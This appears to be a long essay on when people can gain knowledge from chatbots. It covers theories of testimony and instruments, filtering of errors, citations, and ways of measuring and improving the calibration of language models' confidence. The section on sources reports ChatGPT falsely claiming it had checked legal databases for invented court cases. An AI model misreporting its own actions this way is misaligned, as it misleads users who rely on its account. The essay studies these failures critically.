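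Tyler Burge answers that the knowledge belongs to the chain of testimony as a whole, much as a team can produce a proof that no single member fully controls. Carter and Nickel worry that this is dogmatic. We learn from scientific instruments that give their readings in words, and nobody insists that the instruments know anything, so they ask why human testimony should be different. Burge thinks human testimony is reliable because it depends on our rational capacities. That may be true of people, but a source can be reliable for other reasons. A retailer's software, for example, can be reliable because engineers built it to look up the tracking record.

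Still, Stella's case gives only limited support to the idea that readers can gain knowledge from chatbots. She and the physicists make reliable statements because they understand the evidence and report it conscientiously. Their cases show that a speaker can make reliable statements without believing them, but we would need separate evidence that a particular chatbot's statements are reliable.

### Reading an instrument or taking someone's word

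The philosopher Edward Craig distinguished between informants, who tell us things, and sources of information, which we can work things out from. A person can be either. If a courier walks in soaking wet, you can work out that it is raining without him telling you. A thermometer can only be a source of information, and the customer might think of the chatbot the same way.

*Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka 2024) applies a theory by the philosopher Ernest Sosa to chatbots. According to Sosa, a belief based on an instrument is justified only if the instrument is reliable in the situation and the user has some good basis for assuming that it is. She might have seen it give good results many times, as a customer has if ten parcels arrived on the days the chatbot named. She might also have heard from other people that it works, for example by reading the retailer's accuracy figures.

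Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller object that no instrument is perfectly accurate. Even the best atomic clock differs slightly from the ideal second, so Sosa's theory seems to imply that nobody is justified in believing what a clock shows. Iizuka replies that people interpret a clock rather than believe exactly what it shows, so their beliefs can be more cautious than the reading. Someone who sees 1:55:06 normally concludes that it is about 1:55, and a small error doesn't matter to that belief.

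Freiman also worries that theories of instruments deal with dials and lights and leave out the content of what a chatbot puts into words. This doesn't seem decisive, since a thermometer that displayed "It is 26 degrees" would be no harder to learn from than one with a column of mercury. But words do make a chatbot harder to test, because it can produce sentences about anything. A few comparisons are enough to establish how good a thermometer is, since it reports only temperature.

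The customer may instead treat the answer as testimony. Philosophers have long disagreed about when a hearer may believe testimony, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out the dispute. Reductionists, in the tradition of David Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker's statement is reliable, and that these reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony. They would ask the customer why she trusts the retailer's figures. Non-reductionists, in the tradition of Thomas Reid, hold that we may believe what people tell us unless we have reason to doubt it. Their view explains why you can ask a stranger in a foreign city the way to your hotel and believe the answer.

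For a reductionist, learning from testimony is much like reading an instrument. The customer sees what the chatbot wrote, remembers how such answers have turned out before, and infers that this one is probably true. The non-reductionist view would make things easier for her, but its extension to chatbots is doubtful. Reid thought we could rely on testimony because God or nature had disposed people to tell the truth and had given hearers some sense of when to distrust them. Developers do train chatbots to be honest, but knowing this would give her a positive reason to trust them, which is the kind of reason reductionists require. Our sense of when someone is lying or bluffing may also be little use with a machine.

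An example from Lackey shows how a default right to believe can go wrong. Some aliens drop a notebook containing a report, in what looks like English, that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. You have no specific reason to doubt the report, but it would be irrational to believe it, because you have no idea how the aliens use these words or whether they care about accuracy. The first people to use a chatbot were in a somewhat similar position. People who have used one for years know more about how reliable its sentences are.

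Other philosophers think that reductionists and non-reductionists both overlook the assurance a speaker gives. When a friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, she gives you her word, and on the *assurance view* this is part of what justifies your belief. Giving one's word requires intentions, so a chatbot without them can't do it. But suppose that Evelyn overhears your friend, who wasn't talking to her and so gave her no assurance. If Evelyn knows as much about your friend as you do, her belief that the shop is open seems just as well justified as yours. The customer may be in a position like Evelyn's, except that in the customer's case nobody gives anyone an assurance.

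Sanford Goldberg ties being a testifier to responsibility. Responsibility matters a great deal when the package doesn't come, since the customer will want to hold someone responsible, but it is less clear why a source's lack of it would mean she knows any less when the date is right. Many philosophers nevertheless conclude that machines can't testify. Iizuka counts Lackey among them, even though Lackey's own account of what pupils can learn doesn't require the teacher to believe the lesson.

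### Three proposals for chatbots

Freiman would put what we learn from chatbots in a new category, *technology-based beliefs*. Their source isn't human, as with instrument-based beliefs, but it uses natural language, as with testimony-based beliefs. The description is accurate, but Iizuka points out that Freiman has only sketched the category and hasn't said when a technology-based belief is justified. The category therefore doesn't yet help the customer decide whether to stay at home on Thursday.

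Iizuka's own classification depends on how the reader regards the output. A reader who takes it at face value regards the chatbot as a testifier, while one who interprets it and believes something else on that basis regards the chatbot as an instrument. A customer who reads "Thursday" and believes that the package will come on Thursday regards the chatbot as a testifier. If she has noticed that its dates are usually a day early, and so expects the package on Friday, she regards it as an instrument. We treat people in both ways too. When a friend who is always late texts that he is five minutes away, you may reasonably expect him in twenty.

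We can apply this classification without knowing anything about the chatbot's mind, and it describes something careful users do. But whether the customer knows when her package will come doesn't depend only on how she regards the answer. For her to know, the chatbot's dates have to be reliable if she takes the answer at face value, and her rule of adding a day has to be reliable if she uses that instead.

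*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a thesis from Virginia Tech, proposes that we model AI systems as if they were human testifiers. It rejects revising old concepts or inventing new ones for AI, and uses words such as "testimony" only within the model. Scientists similarly treat gas molecules as tiny billiard balls to work out how a gas behaves, without supposing that the molecules are shiny. The thesis draws on the philosopher Mary Hesse, who studied how such analogies work in science.

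In the customer's case, the model suggests some good questions. We would ask about a human adviser's record on the subject and whether he had access to the facts, and both questions make sense for a chatbot. We might also ask whether he would be embarrassed to get it wrong, but that question probably doesn't apply to a chatbot. The proposal is therefore useful to the extent that people can tell which parts of the comparison hold, which may be difficult in the middle of a conversation. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues argue in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that a chatbot's use of "I", and even the pause before it answers, encourage people to see it as a kind of person and to trust it more than they should.

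### Filtering out the mistakes

A reader can learn from a mediocre source if she is good at spotting its errors. Iizuka gives a simple model of this. Suppose that a proportion *a* of a chatbot's answers are true. The reader has a probability *b* of correctly judging whether an answer is true or false, and she believes only the answers that she judges to be true. The probability that an answer she believes is true is then:

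$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{believed}) = \frac{ab}{ab + (1-a)(1-b)}$$

Let *a* be 60% and *b* be 90%. Out of 100 answers, 60 are true, and the reader believes 54 of them. The other 40 are false, and she believes 4. So she believes 58 answers, and 54 of those (about 93%) are true, even though the chatbot is right only 60% of the time.

In this model, the reader is as good at recognising falsehoods as truths. If the false answers are so fluent that she catches only half of them, she believes 54 true answers and 20 false ones, and the proportion of her beliefs that are true falls to 73%. With delivery dates, she may do no better than chance, because Wednesday, Thursday and Friday sound equally likely. In that case *b* is 50%, and the formula gives 60%, the same proportion as if she had believed every answer.

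Iizuka leaves open whether people can filter chatbots' answers this well, and says only experiments could settle the question. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, is more pessimistic. He goes through five ways we ordinarily decide whether to believe what we read, and argues that chatbots frustrate nearly all of them.

One way to judge a source is to look at how the text is written. Someone who can write like a physicist has usually learned some physics, so style is a rough sign of knowledge. But developers train language models to produce text that resembles existing text, so a model can pick up an expert's style without the expert's accuracy. In March 2023, Heersmink or a colleague asked ChatGPT when the *Mona Lisa* was painted, and it answered "1802", which was about three centuries too late, an error that a reader could not have detected from the answer's style.

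Another way is to ask whether the claim itself is plausible. Magnus thinks this still works for rejecting claims. He asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, an idea in the philosophy of science, and it answered that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. You don't need to know any philosophy to see the problem. But plausibility is a poor reason to accept a claim, because a plausible claim may be only a guess. When a person sincerely asserts something plausible, we have more to go on, and Magnus thinks a chatbot can't distinguish asserting from guessing. (Whether its wording can nevertheless reflect how much support it has is a question for a later section.)

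We also test sources on what we already know. If an encyclopedia is right about your home town, you trust it a little more about other towns, since it would be a strange coincidence if it were reliable only on the subjects you know. Magnus found that ChatGPT's answers could be quite good on inductive risk, a widely discussed topic, but terrible on the closely related James-Rudner-Douglas thesis. A reader who had tested it on the first topic would have trusted it on the second.

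Comparing several sources doesn't help much if they are all chatbots. Magnus asks why a reader who also consults traditional sources needs the chatbot at all.

That leaves authority, which Magnus argues a chatbot can't have because it has a model of how people talk but no independent model of what they are talking about. He considers an experiment in which researchers trained a small language model on transcripts of the board game Othello and found that it had developed an internal representation of the board. He replies that this model was trained only on games, whereas a chatbot's training text also includes discussions of Shakespeare's *Othello*, any of which might affect the move it suggests.

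This shows that a chatbot may be unreliable, not that it can't be an authority. A railway timetable has no model of the world and no concern for truth, yet passengers are right to consult it. Magnus says that if a shop's website lists an item as out of stock, he believes it. He would presumably have no less reason to believe a chatbot that reliably copied the same stock record, but he would need a way to tell that it had done so.

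### Answers that come with sources

One way to tell is to follow a citation. When a chatbot links its answer to the carrier's tracking page, the customer can open the page and judge it as she would any other website. Magnus asks why anyone would consult a chatbot together with other sources. One reason is that a document is often much easier to check than to find, which is also why people ask librarians for help.

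Magnus discusses citations mostly as something that chatbots get wrong. In 2023, a judge fined two American lawyers for submitting court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had replied that it had checked legal databases, which it could not do. Magnus thinks the right way to find a citation is an ordinary database search. Many chatbots can now run such searches, so this part of his argument is weaker than it was against the ChatGPT of 2023.

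Retrieval makes an AI system less likely to cite an imaginary source, but a real source may still not support the claim. Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt a working link to a page that contradicted its answer. Such an error is harder to catch than an invented case, because a reader who clicks the link and sees the right logo may think she has checked the answer.

How much a citation helps therefore depends on what the reader does with it. If she reads the page and finds that it gives Thursday as the delivery date, she can know the date from the page without having to trust the chatbot. That is a sensible way to use a chatbot, but it avoids Magnus's objection more than it answers it.

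If she doesn't read the page, she is relying on how often this chatbot's citations support its claims. Somebody has to measure this by comparing a sample of answers with the pages they cite, and she could do it herself on a small scale. If she opens 30 links and 29 of the pages support what the chatbot said, she has the kind of basis that Sosa requires, at least for similar questions. Magnus would warn her that developers keep changing their systems, so last year's figure may not describe the chatbot she is using now. He is right, but that is a reason to repeat the test rather than abandon it.

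### Learning from words that mean nothing

All of this assumes that the chatbot's answer means something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that outputs are strictly meaningless because no suitable intentions lie behind them, but they agree that people still gain knowledge from them. They explain this with an example adapted from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. An ant crawling across the sand happens to leave a trail that looks like the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window." The ant hasn't said anything, but someone who finds the trail will automatically read it as if a competent English speaker had written it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning the reader supplies *ersatz meaning*.

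They think we supply the meaning of chatbots' outputs in the same way. Suppose you ask whether any mammals can fly, and the chatbot answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. On their view, nothing makes "bat" in this answer refer to the animal rather than a cricket bat. You choose the animal because only that reading is relevant to your question, and because you are more likely to learn something from it. They recommend choosing the reading with the greatest expected benefit for your knowledge.

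A reader who applies this policy too generously can make almost any source look accurate, as fans of horoscopes do. For example, "The package will arrive on Thursday" could mean this Thursday or next Thursday. If the customer takes it to mean this Thursday and the package comes a week later, she can't switch to the other reading and count the answer as correct. She has to settle on an interpretation before she finds out what happened.

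Supplying a meaning isn't enough for knowledge, either. If a bat really is stuck in the window, the person who believes the ant's trail is right by luck. On Peter Graham's view, as Carter and Nickel describe it, even wind in the trees that sounded like speech could give a listener knowledge, provided that, in the circumstances, it wouldn't sound like *p* unless *p* were true. This condition is much like the safety condition for outputs. Graham's view implies that the customer could learn a delivery date from a meaningless string of characters, as long as the string wouldn't have read "Thursday" if the package were coming on another day.

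Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't think this would count as testimony. Many people presumably take chatbots' outputs to be assertions, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye leave open whether being mistaken about this would undermine people's justification for believing what they read.

Whether a reader can gain knowledge from an AI system they mistake for a person probably depends on whether their trust rests on that mistake. Suppose a retailer's chatbot tells a customer that her package will arrive on Thursday, and she believes she is chatting with a human clerk. If she trusts the date because this retailer's dates have always been right, it hardly matters whether a person or a machine gave it. But if she trusts it because she assumes a clerk wouldn't name a day without looking up the package, and nothing has looked it up, then her trust rests on a false assumption, and she wouldn't know the package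 was coming on Thursday even if it was.

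## When is an AI's confidence calibrated?

A customer who can't judge a chatbot's dates for herself might still be helped by a number. If "Thursday" came with "70%", she could decide whether to stay at home without knowing how the chatbot chose the day, as long as the number meant something. A calibrated number does, because it matches how often the answers are right. Formally, for every value *c* that the system uses:

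$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) used this definition to show that the image classifiers of the time were more accurate than older ones but much too confident. They point out that nobody can check the equation exactly, because confidence can take any value between 0 and 1 and a test has a limited number of answers. Only one answer may have a confidence of 0.7312, for example.

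The usual solution is to sort the answers into bins, such as 60–70% and 70–80%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by how many answers each bin holds:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here *N* is the number of answers, $n_m$ is the number in bin *m*, and $\text{acc}_m$ and $\text{conf}_m$ are that bin's accuracy and average confidence. An ECE of 0.1 means confidence and accuracy differ by 10 percentage points on average.

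The measured calibration error depends on how answers are grouped into bins by confidence. Suppose a system gives 62% confidence to half its answers and 78% to the other half, but 78% of the first half and 62% of the second half are right. With five equal bins, all the answers fall in the bin from 60% to 80%, where average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the error is 0. With ten equal bins, the two halves fall in separate bins, and confidence differs from accuracy by 16 percentage points in each, so the error is 0.16.

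Small samples also introduce error, so even a perfectly calibrated system will usually show some. If each of its 90% answers has a 90% chance of being right, then in a test with 50 of them, exactly 45 will be right less than one time in five.

### Calibrated but unhelpful

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 delivery dates. It states 90% confidence for 50 of them, and 45 of those are right. It states 50% confidence for the other 50, and 25 of those are right. Its calibration error is 0 because the share of correct dates in each group matches the stated confidence.

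A second chatbot gives the same dates but gives each one 70% confidence. Since 70 of the 100 are right, its calibration error is also 0. But unlike the first chatbot's customers, its customers can't tell which dates to rely on. Calibration alone therefore doesn't show that a system can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, does distinguish the two. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

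$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. For the first chatbot, each right answer at 90% adds 0.01, each wrong answer at 90% adds 0.81, and each answer at 50% adds 0.25 whether it is right or wrong. The total is 0.45 + 4.05 + 12.5 = 17, and dividing by 100 answers gives a score of 0.17. For the second chatbot, 70 right answers add 0.09 each and 30 wrong ones add 0.49 each. The total is 21, so the score is 0.21.

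Statisticians split the score into three parts to show where the difference comes from. If $n_k$ answers have confidence $c_k$, a share $a_k$ of them are right, and $\bar{a}$ is the accuracy overall, then:

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (a_k - \bar{a})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{a}(1-\bar{a})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

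Despite its name, reliability measures miscalibration, so a low value is good. It has little to do with the reliability of a process in Goldman's sense. Resolution measures how far the confidence signal separates answers that are likely to be right from those that aren't. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy, so the confidence signal can't change it.

The table also includes a third chatbot, which gives the same dates but states 99% confidence where the first chatbot stated 90%, and 98% where the first stated 50%.

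| Confidence attached | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 50% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Always 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 99% or 98% | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The third chatbot has the worst score, but it is easier to repair than the second. Anyone who has checked a sample of its answers can replace "99%" with "90%" and "98%" with "50%", which makes the chatbot as good as the first. Guo and colleagues describe this method, called histogram binning, along with several others. Relabelling cannot help the second chatbot, because its numbers contain no information about which dates are right.

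Some researchers therefore report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.74 for the first and third chatbots and 0.5, no better than chance, for the second. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, consider AUROC less useful in practice than calibration because it depends only on the order of the confidence numbers. That seems right for a customer, who sees one answer with "98%" beside it and has nothing to compare it with. A retailer that can relabel the numbers should probably care more about resolution.

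### Several numbers for one answer

So far we have taken the attached confidence as given, but someone has to obtain the number. Suppose a chatbot without a tracking record replies, "It will arrive on Thursday." We could treat at least four kinds of number as its confidence. The values below are invented.

The most direct source of a confidence measure is the token probabilities that the model already computes. Suppose the five words had probabilities of 0.6, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.5. Multiplying them gives 0.15, the probability of this exact sentence. This is a poor measure of confidence in Thursday, because some of the remaining probability belongs to other wordings of the same claim, such as "Your package should come Thursday". Long sentences also get low values just because they are long. Researchers often correct for length by taking the *n*th root of the product, where *n* is the number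 of tokens, which gives 0.69 here. We could also use only the probability of "Thursday", which was 0.5.

Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem because the whole answer is a letter, such as B. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that the largest models they tested at Anthropic were well calibrated on such tests when the input listed the options. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse.

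For ordinary prose, we can instead ask the same question repeatedly and see how far the replies agree in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues' version of this is *semantic entropy*, which *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes in three steps:

1. Sample several replies to the same question.
2. Group the replies that mean the same thing. Two replies belong together if each implies the other, so "It'll be there Thursday" joins "It will arrive on Thursday". "It will arrive on Thursday morning" doesn't, because the implication runs only one way.
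3. Calculate how widely the replies are spread over the groups.

The simplest formula for the last step, which *HalluScan* (2026) uses, takes $p_k$ to be the share of replies in group *k*:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

If six out of ten replies mean Thursday, three mean Friday and one means Wednesday, the entropy is 0.90 (using natural logarithms). It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

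High entropy suggests that the model may be making something up. But entropy describes the whole set of replies, so it would still be 0.90 if the customer had received the one reply that said Wednesday. The share of replies that mean Thursday, which is 60%, is a number we can test for calibration. Replies can also agree because the model makes the same mistake every time. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) adds that semantic entropy isn't reliable by itself, since small changes to a model can greatly alter the probabilities used to calculate it.

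Kadavath and colleagues had a language model rate its own answers. They sampled an answer, put it back into the model's input with the question, and asked whether the proposed answer was (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability that the model gives to "(A)". They tested this on trivia, arithmetic, story completion, maths word problems and programming. Without worked examples in the input, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were much more likely to be right than answers in general. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it rated one of them also helped, though less for long answers.

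Finally, we can ask the model to state a percentage. The chatbot may reply "95%".

| Signal | Value for "It will arrive on Thursday" |
|---|---|
| Probability of the exact sentence | 15% |
| The same, corrected for length | 69% |
| Probability of the word "Thursday" | 50% |
| Share of replies that mean Thursday | 60% |
| P(True) | 72% |
| Stated percentage | 95% |

These values don't contradict each other. The 15% is about one form of words, while the 60% is about what the model would say if someone asked again. But it makes no sense to ask whether "the chatbot's confidence" is calibrated until we have picked one of them. (Users also judge confidence from words such as "probably", which the next section discusses.)

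Real models differ about as much. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open-weight models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They asked for the model's confidence in all four options of each question, including the three wrong ones. They used P(True), a stated percentage and a seven-step verbal scale from "very low" to "very high", which they converted into numbers. These are the calibration errors for the chat versions of the three larger models:

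| Model | P(True) | Stated percentage | Verbal scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

Only one option in four is right, so a model that stated 100% for every option would have an error of 0.75. The stated percentages of two of these models had errors close to 0.75, although Qwen3 30B picks the right option 83% of the time.

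The same confidence measure can give different values for the same answer, depending on who appears to have written it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put identical answers either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's message. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, on average by 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for the stated percentage and 27 for the verbal scale. Kadavath and colleagues had noted that their models had no explicit way to tell their own text from other people's. Chat formats now label who wrote what, and the differences Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found suggest that the label affects the rating. Moving the answer into the user's message generally reduced the calibration error without retraining.

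### What the definition needs

To measure the calibration of whichever signal we choose, we need only a number for each answer and a verdict on whether that answer was right, and neither has to come from a mind.

The retailer in the earlier example checked 1,000 shipping answers, half of them read from a tracking record. It found that 96% of answers were correct when the software had retrieved a record, and 28% when it hadn't. The retailer could program its website to print the matching percentage beside each answer. On the answers it checked, the calibration error would be 0 and the Brier score 0.12. The printed percentage would come from a one-line rule, and nobody would say that the rule believes anything.

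The retailer could also print "62%" beside every shipping answer. That would be calibrated too, with a Brier score of 0.24. So a single answer can have two different calibrated percentages, which is the generality problem again. The Brier score gives the retailer a reason to prefer the narrower classes, but if every answer had its own class, the retailer would have no basis for choosing the next answer's percentage. For the same reason, it should test its percentages on answers it didn't use to calculate them.

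Kadavath and colleagues use mental language, but their results don't depend on it. They say that P(True) indicates whether the model "believes" a response is valid, and they call another measure P(IK), for "I know". They mention an example from the AI researcher Owain Evans that shows the danger of taking these names literally. A model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 could pick at random and be right about three times in four. A P(IK) of 75% would then be accurate even if the model knew nothing about composite numbers. A later section discusses whether any confidence signal amounts to a degree of belief.

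The definition of calibration needs a standard of correctness. Even a predicted delivery date can be hard to judge. If the prediction is Thursday, and the courier finds nobody at home that evening and comes back on Friday, the retailer has to decide whether "Thursday" was right, and the calibration error will depend on that decision. Long answers are harder to judge because one reply may contain nine true claims and one false one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard both correctness and confidence as unsolved problems for open-ended text, and they limit their practical proposals to tasks that people can already mark right or wrong.

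Answer keys can also be wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a widely used set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. According to a wiki article of the same name, an investigation by the organisation FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to its text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. If so, a model that answered all of those questions correctly with 100% confidence would be marked right only about 70% of the time and would look badly overconfident.

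### Easy questions and hard ones

Changing the set of questions can also reverse the verdict on whether a model is calibrated. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's models to state their confidence as a percentage with each answer, using questions from *Humanity's Last Exam* and GSM8K, a set of simple maths word problems. Their error measure resembles ECE but squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root at the end, so large gaps count for more. All figures are percentages.

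| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Hard | 8 | 93 | 83 |
| o1 | Easy | 96 | 100 | 4 |
| o3 | Hard | 20 | 55 | 34 |
| o3 | Easy | 97 | 84 | 24 |

On the hard questions, o3 looks much better calibrated than o1, but it looks much worse on the easy ones because it is underconfident. By contrast, o1 stated very high confidence almost regardless of the question, so it looks well calibrated on the easy questions, which it nearly always gets right.

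Even o3's better result on the hard questions may not mean much. When Han and colleagues replaced each model's percentages with random numbers between 0 and 100, o3's calibration error rose only from 34 to 36. Its original percentages were spread widely, so they were lower on average than o1's, but they had little resolution, meaning that o3's answers were hardly more likely to be right when it gave a high percentage than when it gave a low one.

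The prompt mattered too. When Han and colleagues also asked the models to explain their confidence, o3's error on the easy questions fell from 24 to 9, even though o3 didn't give the explanations. A calibration figure therefore applies only to a particular model, question set and prompt.

*Humanity's Last Exam* is more likely to show overconfidence because of how its questions were chosen. According to Scale Labs' results page, a question could enter the set only if several leading models failed it (or, for multiple choice, did no better than chance). Imagine a perfectly calibrated model that gives 1,000 answers with 70% confidence and gets 700 right. If we keep only the 300 questions it got wrong, its confidence is still 70% but its accuracy is 0%. Newer models had no part in the selection, but they may share some of the older models' mistakes. So the test measures overconfidence on questions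 that earlier models failed, and ordinary users may see less overconfidence than it shows.

Even when a model is trained to estimate its chance of answering correctly, its calibration still depends on the questions. To produce this estimate, called P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer each trivia question 30 times, then trained it to predict from the question alone what share of its answers were right. The predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions, but on other tasks they were often poorly calibrated and mostly too low. For story completion, they were low for almost every question, which made them nearly useless. Training on a mixture of tasks that included story completion solved that problem, but a retailer whose customers can ask anything can't train a model on every kind of question.

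### Current models

Scale AI's results page for *Humanity's Last Exam* gives some idea of how models' stated confidence has changed. In August 2025, the most accurate model on the page had an accuracy of 25% and a calibration error of 50. In a later version, which includes an update from September 2026, the most accurate model has an accuracy of 55% and an error of 39, and errors across the whole table range from 20 to 89. According to the wiki article, as of February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had an error of 46, GPT-5 Pro 49, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 50 and Kimi K2.5 67.

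Some of the improvement would have happened even if the models' confidence had never changed. A model that always states 95% confidence has a calibration error of 70 points when it gets 25% of the answers right and 40 points when it gets 55% right. The current leader's error is also about 40 points. Without each model's average confidence, we can't tell how much of the progress comes from better calibration and how much comes from fewer mistakes.

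Two other models in the newer table make a more informative comparison. Both are right about 46% of the time, but one has a calibration error of 20 and the other 51. This shows that calibration on these questions can be much better without higher accuracy, though the lower error could still come from stating lower percentages on every question.

Developers publish little about their models' calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They describe this as an illustration, not a full survey. Some evaluators also use the word "calibration" differently. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, say that they measure "knowledge calibration", but their index penalises wrong answers and favours admitting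 ignorance, so a model could do well on it without producing any confidence signal.

### What post-training does to calibration

Post-training can harm calibration. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained on human preferences looked badly miscalibrated. Raising the models' *temperature* setting to 2.5, which made their probabilities more even, largely fixed this on three tests. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 documented a similar loss of calibration after post-training.

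Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues have since measured the effect on newer open-weight models. They compared each pretrained base model with its chat version on MMLU, using the probabilities of the answer letters as the measure of confidence.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat | ECE, base | ECE, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
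| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Every model became more accurate but less well calibrated. The Brier scores also became worse in every case, so the gain in accuracy didn't make up for the loss in calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested the chat models without the chat format and showed that most of the loss came from the training itself, which added 13 percentage points to the average error. The format added almost 3 more.

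Base models are well calibrated even though nobody trains them to be, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Suppose that when 70% of a base model's replies to a question agree, the answer they share is right only 60% of the time. The model would then predict text better if it moved some probability away from those answers. Pretraining improves prediction, so it should already have made such an easy change. But the change is easy only if the network can work out, before it writes the first word, how often it would give each answer. It probably can when asked for the capital of France, but not when given a long maths problem.

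They proved part of this argument and tested the rest in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 replies per question, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share of the replies as the confidence signal. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly all cases. Many chat models weren't, and were typically overconfident. Among three versions of one Mistral model, the base version and a version trained only to imitate sample conversations were better calibrated than a version also trained on preferences between responses. This fits the theory, because imitation training still rewards accurate prediction, while preference training rewards something else.

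Nakkiran and colleagues found that even small base models were well calibrated, whereas Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with size. The two groups used different signals and questions, which may be enough to explain the disagreement.

Reasoning step by step also worsened calibration on maths problems. Base models that reasoned first were underconfident. On simple problems, the most common answer was almost always right, even when many of the 50 replies disagreed with it.

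Reinforcement learning, which developers use to train many reasoning models, creates a further problem. According to *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026), the standard method rewards only correct answers, so it penalizes a wrong answer no more when the model's confidence is high. Yu and colleagues instead reward agreement in meaning among a model's correct answers and discourage it among incorrect ones. They prefer this to rewarding the model for stating percentages that match its results because, they argue, stated percentages vary with the wording of an answer even when its meaning stays the same.

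*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) keeps the stated percentages but identifies another obstacle. If a model begins this training by stating nearly the same high percentage every time, it rarely tries others, so the reward can do little to improve its calibration. The remedy is to first train the model on a wider range of percentages, based on its own attempts at each question. The paper reports better calibration and better separation of right from wrong answers across 16 benchmarks. So post-training doesn't have to damage calibration, at least when developers measure it.

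With reasoning models, it also matters when we read the signal. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before reasoning, which estimates how likely the model is to solve the problem, from confidence afterwards, which estimates how likely the answer it reached is to be right. A model's confidence might properly rise from 40% to 95% because it found a way to check its answer. If we judged both numbers by the same standard, we could wrongly conclude that one was a mistake.

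*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that the kind of post-training affects when a model's confidence is useful. On maths problems, confidence was most reliable for choosing between finished attempts after reinforcement learning. It was most useful before reasoning began after distillation, in which a model generates text and learns from another model's feedback on it. Later in the reasoning, the distilled models' confidence could become inversely calibrated, so that higher confidence went with a lower chance of being right.

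## Does the wording of an answer match its support?

Most chatbots don't show a percentage beside their answers, so the wording can mislead users even when the system contains a well-calibrated number. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, imagines a model that answers 50 trivia questions with 70% confidence and gets 35 right, which makes it perfectly calibrated. But it words every answer as "The answer is X", so users who trust these answers will be wrong 30% of the time without any warning.

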